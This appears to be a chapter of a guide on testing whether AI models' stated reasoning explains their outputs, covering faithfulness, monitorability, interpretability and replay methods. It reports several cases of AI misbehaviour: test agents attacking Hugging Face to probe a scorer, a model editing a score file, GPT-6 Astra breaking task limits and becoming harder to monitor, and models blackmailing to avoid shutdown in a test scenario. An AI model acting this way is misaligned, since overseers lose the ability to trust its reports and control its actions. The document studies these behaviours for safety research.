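In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine the agents' records. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

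The researchers had two main sets of records. One contained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and unedited recorded reasoning of one agent run. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts for the final visit.

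Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. At TRAIL's rate of about 35 minutes per trace, that would take roughly 760 hours, and three people working ten hours a day for six days have only 180. Many of the transcripts were also extremely long. The researchers therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which sorted messages into categories and searched the transcripts.

They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. In a random sample of 30 agent runs, they found 9 that had received tasks that led back to a single coordinating agent. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

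Wijk and colleagues are more cautious about motive than about the counts. They write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than by stealing answer keys. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and their messages were largely about how to get a passing score anyway. The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so stolen answer keys would have been of little use.

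As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had not built that check. The scorer's code alone would not have explained the agents' interest in it, but the agents' messages and reasoning showed the mistaken belief. The conclusion still relies partly on recorded reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the agents' actions.

The report states several limits on its evidence. A small fraction of the relevant messages and actions was missing from the data. The researchers had to reconstruct timestamps, and they merged two categories of message because a classifier could not reliably tell them apart. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified passages, though only on a small scale. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except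 where the report notes otherwise.

The researchers also had to rely on an AI system that might be untrustworthy. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), much of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. They also misread "PHASEONE" in the messages as a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

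Records of the July runs also can't show how the models acquired the tendency to act this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants a full investigation to cover, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects the investigation could take weeks or months.

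## Judging whether the model's stated reasons explain its output

If the notice of the block mentioned the €300 limit, the third model call had the true reason in its input and still wrote a false one. The easiest way for the manager to look into how that happened is to read what the model wrote about its reasons. Wijk and colleagues used the agents' recorded reasoning in this way to explain the attack on Hugging Face. How much such text can explain depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the output.

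Faithfulness is separate from truth. The sentence about the 30-day window is false, but it would be a faithful account of a mistake if the model had miscounted the days. It would be unfaithful if the model had ignored the delivery date.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and explanations

A trace may hold three kinds of text that look like reasons.

| Text | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
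|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | What the model wrote before its answer, and so what it could draw on while writing the answer | Whether something it never wrote down also affected the answer |
| A provider's summary of the reasoning | Roughly which topics the reasoning covered | The exact wording, and anything the summary omits |
| An explanation in the answer or after it | What the customer or the manager read | Whether the stated reason played any part |

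A model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next token. Raw reasoning can therefore influence the answer that follows it. But the prompt is also part of that input, so a document or instruction in the prompt can affect the answer directly without appearing in the reasoning.

Suppose the provider returned raw reasoning for span 8. If it reads "Over the €300 limit. Simpler to say the window has passed", the manager knows that the model had the limit and planned to give the false reason. If it reads "Delivered 15 July, 43 days ago", the model probably misread the August date, and the shop could fix that by supplying the number of days instead. If it reads "Window has passed, decline politely", it only gives the reply's reason one step earlier. Span 8 has 80 output tokens, so if the provider includes reasoning in that count, the reasoning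 can't be longer than a few sentences.

A summary of a model's reasoning is weaker evidence than the full text because an influence can be left out of the reasoning itself or lost in the summary. If the reasoning mentioned an influence 75% of the time and the summaries kept 80% of those mentions (both figures are invented), the summaries would show it only 60% of the time. A summary may also make hesitant or confused reasoning read like an orderly argument. Outside testers don't always get the full text either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to the reasoning of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 instead.

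The manager could also ask the assistant why it refused. That starts a new model call, which reads the old conversation and writes a plausible account of it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) points out that people can't distinguish a genuine report on internal states from an invented one through conversation alone. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, therefore inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and asked the model what it noticed. In some settings the model named the right concept, so such reports can sometimes reflect internal states. The shop can't run this test, so it can't tell whether the assistant's explanation is genuine.

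Specialists also mistake a model's written reasoning, which researchers usually call chain of thought (CoT), for an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used CoT, 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did.

### How a hint experiment works

Researchers can't read off what produced an answer, so they create an influence themselves and check whether the text mentions it. The experiment runs as follows:

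1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)."
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to A.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

If 200 answers out of 1,000 change to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 78 of them, the mention rate is 39%. Some answers would have changed without the hint, because a model's answers vary. If 20 of the 200 changed by chance, the hint didn't influence them, and the rate among the rest would be 78 out of 180, or 43%. Researchers who don't correct for chance changes therefore make the model look less faithful than it is.

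Turpin, Michael and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes how they built sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the final answers, but the reasoning didn't mention it. This rules out the simplest explanation, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

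### Results on reasoning models

In 2023, models wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which seems to have made their stated reasons more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mention hints significantly more often than other models do, even after allowing for false positives. It suggests that training with rule-based rewards may be the reason, but this remains a hypothesis because developers don't publish full details of their training.

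DeepSeek-R1 still acknowledged the hints in only 39% of cases when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested it alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a commentary on the paper, notes that disclosure varied with the type of hint. Claude never mentioned in its reasoning that it had taken the answer from a piece of code, but it sometimes mentioned a visual pattern. Chen and colleagues also found reasoning that left out simple reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The commentary questions whether "reward hacking" is the right name for what they tested and prefers "rationalizing" or "falsification", but describes the result as highly informative.

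A year later, *Lie to Me* (2026) reported a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure. The paper gives three likely reasons: its hints were more explicit, the version of the model tested through an online service may have been newer, and the model that judged the texts accepted a broader range of wording as an acknowledgment. Only the second would mean that the model itself had changed. An operator therefore can't apply a published rate to its own traces, even for a model with the same name. Both studies found that omissions are common. Even at 74.8%, the reasoning for about one in four influenced answers never mentioned the influence.

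Sometimes a model's stated reasoning denies that there was a hint, rather than just leaving it out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from earlier research in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question and then gave the hinted answer. A shop that searched its model's stored reasoning for the word "limit" could find "no limit applies here" and draw the wrong conclusion.

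*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, without artificial planted hints, though at low rates. The low rates are somewhat reassuring for everyday use, but less so for a complaint, because complaints are concentrated among the requests in which something went wrong.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes how these studies count unfaithful reasoning, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a model might try the hinted option first and then find sound arguments for it, in which case the text would be an accurate but incomplete account. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a related effect, in which hidden information influences small choices within a chain of reasoning while every step still sounds plausible.

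The shop's assistant might have to judge from photographs whether a customer has worn a returned coat. A note saying that she often returns things might push it toward "worn" on each close call, even if every sentence of its reasoning described a real crease or mark. Checking that reasoning for logical gaps wouldn't reveal the note's effect. A customer who disputes the decision would want to know about the note, whether the reasoning is called unfaithful or incomplete.

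### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

A reply to Chen and colleagues, posted with the paper on the forum LessWrong, argues that their hints needed too little reasoning to be a fair test. A model does a fixed number of calculation steps per token, which is more than enough to use a professor's suggestion without writing anything down. A long plan needs more steps, so the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back, which puts at least part of the plan in the text.

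*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, separates a model's propensity to write out its reasoning from the necessity of doing so. The hint experiments mostly measure propensity, which training can change, and they do so on simple questions. Necessity depends on how hard the task is for that model, so it is a firmer basis for trusting the written reasoning, but it gives no reason to trust it on easy tasks.

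METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested whether a model needed a clue to reach the right answer. The researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard math problems with whole-number answers, which made a lucky guess very unlikely. They kept only problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts without help. If the model then answered correctly when given a clue, it must have used the clue.

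They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured the probability the model gave to each solution when it had to answer without writing anything first. They called a clue trivial if that probability was 99% or more, and said it required written reasoning if it was 1% or less. The three clues they copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model they tried.

For clues that models had to work through in writing, METR examined 21,272 runs and found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor admitted to using a clue. This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. For example, a clue might give the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model might write that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR's strict definition counts this as unfaithful because the text gives a false source, while the relaxed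 definition counts it as faithful because the text shows the full calculation. By the strict definition, the models weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues.

A model's stated reasoning can often help someone looking for misconduct even when it leaves out something that influenced the answer. METR gave OpenAI's o3 model a problem with another model's reasoning and answer, and asked whether that model had used a clue, which o3 wasn't shown. It detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. It did nearly as well when the clues were trivial, even though the reasoning often didn't mention them. An investigator can notice that the reasoning doesn't lead to the answer, even if the text doesn't say where the answer came from.

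Those rates would produce many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 stored runs contain it. The detector would flag about 99 of them, along with about 3,800 (3.8%) of the other 99,900. Only about one flag in 39 would be correct, so a person would still have to read the flagged runs. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often than they normally would.

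This research is mostly discouraging for the refund case. A model needs hardly any calculation to write that a return window has passed, so its reasoning doesn't have to include whatever produced that sentence. The research is more encouraging for investigators of long agent runs, because an agent planning an attack over hundreds of steps has to work out much more in writing.

### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

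Many researchers now measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines it as whether a person or another model can use a model's reasoning to determine if it is taking dangerous actions. The reasoning may leave out a lot and still be sufficient for this purpose. The paper distinguishes monitorability from consistency between reasoning and output, since a model may write a safe plan and then produce something harmful.

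OpenAI reports monitorability for its own models, using tests in which one model carries out a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. Some tests change the input, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the first model's answer, as in a hint experiment. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the first model took on a task with few possible solutions, or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

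The score combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases the monitor catches, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of harmless ones it clears. OpenAI calls it g-mean², the square of the two rates' geometric mean:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that catches 90% of the real cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the harmless cases.

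OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) says the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It stresses that the findings on evading monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. But the system card reports that monitorability also declined in tests without that instruction, which are closer to what an ordinary operator would see.

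Most of that decline came from shorter reasoning, including more empty or nearly empty texts. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, much of the gap disappeared, but it remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both, the added information shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On impossible programming tasks, Astra's reasoning often described a workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol's more openly described it as a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate concealment.

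The final answers sometimes changed in the opposite direction from the reasoning. In the test with the patient's opinion, Astra's answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did, although its reasoning had become less informative. An investigator who has both texts should read both and shouldn't assume that the hidden reasoning discloses more than the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this kind of divergence in open-weight models.

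Astra can also do much longer tasks without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the length may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity. METR's finding of three exceptions in 21,272 runs applies to tasks that the models of 2025 couldn't do silently, and that group shrinks as models improve. Korbak and colleagues had also raised the possibility that future designs might reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would leave little to read however hard the task was.

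OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide working steps inside unrelated, innocent-looking text. The critique *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* accepts that monitorability fell but says the claim that Astra can't hide steps this way is unjustified. The objection is reasonable, because failing to draw out an ability in a test doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

Even when a model's reasoning is clear, its actions may not match it. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks with limits on what it was allowed to attack. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, the model discussed those limits in its reasoning every time, yet often then broke them. If the shop's stored reasoning included "I must give the true reason for the refusal", that would show that the instruction had reached the model, but not that the model followed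 it.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. METR accepts that nobody can take everything in the reasoning at face value. Korbak and colleagues want developers to preserve written reasoning as a safety tool, but their title calls the opportunity "fragile". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper. Both sides can agree that a mention of the €300 limit in the reasoning would be useful evidence, but that its absence would prove very little. They differ on how much of the most important behaviour is too complex for a model to carry out without written reasoning, and the answer changes with each new model.

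### Comparing a model's account with its internal values

Hint experiments show that a model's account of its reasoning is incomplete. To find out how the model produced its output, researchers have to examine the numbers inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced which internal features (patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts) influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

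Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the example of a model adding 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the result, and the other worked out the last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1.

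The model's answer was right, and its explanation described a correct way to add the two numbers, so a reader of the trace would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The same may be true of the shop's assistant. Its training text probably contains many polite refusals that mention a return window, so it could have learned to give that reason even if a different process led to this refusal.

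The method can also support a model's account. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its reasoning described taking the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found internal features for that step. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

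These results have large limits. Anthropic states that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools may introduce some of what they show. The missing cosine calculation could in principle have been in the part that the method doesn't capture. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the input of span 8 is much longer, at 2,720 tokens.

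### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer method that takes less work to apply. It turns a model's internal state into a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

A model processes each token in a series of layers. Let h_ℓ,t be the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and let h_final,t′ be the list at the last layer for that token or a later one. The researchers calculate how much a small change in the first alters the second, and average this over positions and over a thousand prompts:

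J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read a particular state h_ℓ, they multiply it by this average and apply the model's own final step, the matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Averaging over many prompts separates concepts the model could put into words from those it happens to be about to write.

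A list of words alone would only show a correlation, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the model's internal state. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and found "Soccer" near the top of the list just before the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

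They also split the internal pattern for a concept into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. What a model can report therefore depends mainly on a small part of its internal state.

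Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment that is especially relevant to the refund case. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said French when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Well-practised tasks can bypass the part of the state that the lens reads, and writing a stock phrase to turn down a refund might be such a task. If so, the lens might show nothing useful just before the false sentence, and asking the model about its reasons wouldn't help either.

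The lens has shown things that the written output didn't state. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. While it wrote the false values, the words listed by the lens included "manipulation". Anthropic reads this as a sign of the model's intentions, but the word alone doesn't establish that. The pattern behind the word might represent a judgement about the edit without having led to it. To rule this out, the researchers would have to remove the pattern and see whether the model still made the edit.

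The paper describes other limits. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate to one another, and some of the lists it produces make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens is enough to catch a misaligned model. Most of the results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of them on an open-weight model.

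The shop can't use either method on span 8 without the internal values. If it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it could apply the published code for the lens to the stored prompt. Finding "limit" on the lens's list just before the false reason would suggest that the true reason was represented inside the model, even if it never appeared in the output. Finding "late" would suggest a mistake about the date. Neither finding would be conclusive without a swap to see whether the sentence changed.

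### Cited documents

Many assistants retrieve documents to help them answer, which is commonly called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and cite those documents in support. A citation is another kind of stated reason, since it implies that the statement came from that document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually relied on the document. A model may instead write something it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalization.

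In their experiment, up to 57% of the citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model hadn't relied on the cited document. That is the highest figure they found, and it comes from 2024 models, so it doesn't give a rate for current products. The distinction between correct and faithful citations still applies to current products, because a correct citation looks the same in a trace whether or not the model used the document.

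Suppose the reply in the refund case had cited `doc_14`, the shop's page on returns. The manager could confirm that span 5 retrieved the page, that its text was in the input of the third model call and that the page gives a 30-day window. The citation would support the 30-day window but not the claim that the window had passed, which depends on the delivery date. She still couldn't tell whether the model had taken the 30-day figure from the page.

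Whether the assistant relied on the page or on its training would matter if the shop extended its return window to 45 days. An assistant that relied on the page would give the new number, but one that relied on its training might still write "30 days" and cite the page. A check that only confirms that each cited document exists and was in the input would miss this. The reply might also fail to cite a document that influenced it. If one of the other two retrieved documents, say an old notice about late returns, had prompted the false sentence, the reply might cite only `doc_14`, and an investigator who followed the citation would never open the notice.

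## Testing what caused an output by running the call again

To find out whether the page on returns led the assistant to its false reason, the manager needs to know what the assistant would have written without that page. The trace doesn't show this, because it records one call with one outcome. For the €300 limit, she could work out the alternative from the text of the rule. There is no such text for a language model, so she has to send the recorded input to the model again, with and without the page, and compare the replies. Running a recorded call again, unchanged or with one change, is called a replay.

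### How to run a replay test

To test the page on returns (`doc_14`), the manager does the following:

1. Restore the third model call with the same prompt, tool definitions, model version and settings.
2. Write down what counts as the behaviour, here a reply that gives the return window as the reason for the refusal.
3. Send the unchanged call many times and check that the behaviour appears again.
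4. Make a second version of the call without the page and leave everything else alone.
5. Send both versions equally often, alternating between them.
6. Count how often each version produces the behaviour, and compare the rates.

If 200 unchanged replays never produce the false reason, its true rate is probably below 1.5%. The original reply may have been a rare accident, or the provider may have changed something since August. The replays can't show which, and the manager has nothing to compare the altered version with.

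She should keep the temperature at its normal setting, because setting it to zero would give one stable answer but test a different system. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so a model that gives the false reason in about a third of its replies at the normal setting might never give it. Alternating the versions helps ensure that if the provider changes its servers halfway through the test, the change affects both equally. Whoever sorts the replies shouldn't know which version produced them.

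A handful of replays is not enough for one case. If the true rate is 31%, five replays will include no false reason about 16% of the time. Seyedghorban and colleagues could use five runs per task because they averaged over many tasks. The manager has only one call to explain, so all her replays must come from that call.

### Why identical requests can get different replies

Most of the variation between replays comes from the random choice of tokens, but replies can differ even at temperature zero. A common explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this explanation is incomplete, because the same chip gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same multiplication.

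Rounding is still involved, according to the study. It can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

In practice, the number of requests that a server processes together, known as the batch size, varies with how many other customers are using the service at that moment. To stay fast, the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches, so it adds the same numbers in a different order. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

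Thinking Machines Lab prompted a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, and 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" while eight gave it as "New York City".

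The remedy is to rewrite the basic calculation routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first version of the rewritten routines and 42 seconds with an improved one. An operator could accept that slowdown for an investigation even if it wouldn't for daily traffic.

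In September 2025, the study described nearly all model services as non-deterministic for this reason. Some providers accept a seed, which can fix the random choice between tokens but not the batch size. An operator should therefore check its provider's current documentation for a promise of identical outputs, not just a seed setting. It can also test the promise by sending one stored call 100 times at temperature zero, at busy and quiet hours, and counting the distinct replies.

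The shop would need many replays even if the model always gave the same reply to the same input. If the reply changed when the shop removed the page, the page's content could be the cause, or the model could have been so close to choosing either reply that any small change to the input might have switched it.

### The refund case in 400 replays

The manager sends each version 200 times at the original settings, with these invented results:

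| Version | Replays | Replies with the false reason | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With `doc_14`, as recorded | 200 | 62 | 31.0% |
| Without `doc_14` | 200 | 9 | 4.5% |

The difference is 26.5 percentage points. To see how far chance could have moved it, she calculates its standard error:

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.045 × 0.955 / 200) ≈ 0.0358

The 95% interval is 0.265 ± 1.96 × 0.0358, or about 19.5 to 33.5 percentage points. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, and the page did make the false reason more common.

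The model didn't give the false reason in the other 138 replays with the page, so the page doesn't always cause the mistake. It isn't the only cause either, because the model made the mistake nine times without it. The rates apply only to this prompt. To learn how many customers the page has misled, the shop would have to replay a sample of other blocked refunds.

The third call is short, so the 400 replays use only about a million input tokens and 32,000 output tokens. Smaller effects take more replays to detect. The shop would need about 1,500 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 5% from one of 3%.

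### Whether the document was necessary in this one case

The customer is asking whether the page caused the reply she received, not about rates. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines a quantity for such questions, the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a certain factor, given that both occurred.

The replays can only limit the possible values of PN, because no single run shows what happens both with the page and without it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, each with its own random draws for choosing tokens, 310 give the false reason with the page and 45 give it without the page. If all 45 are among the 310, the other 265 needed the page. If none of the 45 are among the 310, all 310 needed it. PN therefore lies between 265/310, or about 0.855, and 1.

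With p₁ for the rate with the page and p₀ for the rate without it, and p₁ larger than p₀, the general formula is:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that whatever else affected the reply was unrelated to whether the page was in the input. The replays meet this condition for the stored prompt, because the manager decides which version contains the page. The replays must also represent the original call. If the provider quietly changed the model in September, the figures apply to the September model.

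The formula treats the two rates as exact, but each is an estimate from 200 replays. With only nine false replies in one group, the lower limit of 0.855 could reasonably be from about 0.72 to 0.93. The manager could narrow this range with more replays, but not the gap between the lower limit and 1. To get a single value for PN, she would have to assume that the page never prevents a false reason that the model would otherwise have given. PN would then equal the lower limit. The assumption is plausible here but not certain, since a page that states the window clearly might sometimes keep the model from wrongly treating 12 days as outside it.

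Tian and Pearl note that courts have often looked for a factor that more than doubles the risk before holding someone responsible. Without confounding, more than doubling the risk means that PN is above 0.5, or "more probable than not". In the refund case, the page multiplied the rate by almost seven.

The page was probably necessary for this customer's false reply, but it doesn't reliably trigger that reply. Most customers whose prompts contained the same page would have received a different reply. Tian and Pearl define the probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding a factor would produce the outcome in a case that had neither the factor nor the outcome. By their formula, that probability is only 28% to 32% here.

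The shop can't get these results by counting false replies in its stored traces. The retrieval step tends to find the page when a customer mentions dates or lateness, and such messages may lead the model to write about the window even without the page. Tian and Pearl show that when such confounding is possible, observed counts alone leave PN anywhere from 0 to 1. An investigator can still use counts from traces to tighten the limits that an experiment puts on PN. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens them further by adding partial knowledge of which factors influence which others.

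### Finding the influential sentences with ContextCite

The manager had a suspect. Without one, she would have to test every sentence in the prompt, and 400 replays for each would soon become expensive. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a cheaper method for finding which parts of the input led a model to write a particular statement. They call this context attribution. The method works as follows:

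1. Split the retrieved text into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go.
3. Calculate the probability p that the model would now write the original statement.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts p from which sentences were present.

The formula adds up one weight for each sentence that is present:

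ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v is 1 if a sentence was present and 0 if it wasn't, and the weight w is that sentence's score. The logarithm puts probabilities on a scale without upper or lower limits, which suits a sum. On this scale, the rise from 4.5% to 31% in the refund case is about 2.3. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so 32 trials were enough for an example with 98 sentences, two of which mattered most.

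The researchers tested the method on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Even with 32 trials, it consistently predicted the effects of removing sentences better than the less compute-intensive methods they compared it with. They also planted instructions in the context to try to hijack the model's reply, and the planted text got the highest score more than 95% of the time. An operator could use the method to find the web page or support ticket that misled an agent.

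The scores measure what contributed to a statement, which may differ from what supports it. A mismatch can be useful. If the returns page scored high for the false sentence, for example, the manager would know that the model had drawn on a page that can't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a model checked its own answers better when given only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole context.

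ContextCite needs the probability of a given text, which a provider that returns only finished replies doesn't supply. The shop could estimate it by counting replies, but 32 trials with 200 replies each would take 6,400 calls. ContextCite also scores the exact wording of the recorded sentence, while the manager counted any reply that gave the false reason, however the model phrased it.

### Resampling the steps of recorded reasoning

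When a provider returns the model's raw reasoning, an investigator can also test how steps in that reasoning affected the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested each sentence by letting the model continue to a final answer. They compared the answers from 100 continuations that kept the sentence with those from continuations where the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. Earlier researchers often cut the reasoning off partway and forced the model to answer, which misses an early step whose effect appears only later.

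In one of their problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was initially on course to answer 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three digits, so the right answer is 19. The model's chance of reaching 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 would not have revealed the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

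In 20 solutions to ten hard math problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each position takes about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens, per solution.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether a stated motive affected a model's decision. The researchers gave four models a known test scenario in which a model may blackmail somebody to avoid being shut down. The reasoning sometimes contained sentences that seemed to explain the decision, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences hardly changed the decision to blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. An investigator who infers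 a motive from recorded reasoning, as Wijk and colleagues partly did for the Hugging Face attack, would need this kind of test to confirm it.

The researchers also found that a model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so a single deletion can make an important step look irrelevant. They kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, which took only one to four attempts for the sentences about survival.

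Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can identify the important steps from the text alone. They ran 50 continuations from each step and called a step consequential if it clearly changed the chance of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps in one small model's solutions were consequential. In one example, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made an error. Only the second doubt had an effect, raising the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

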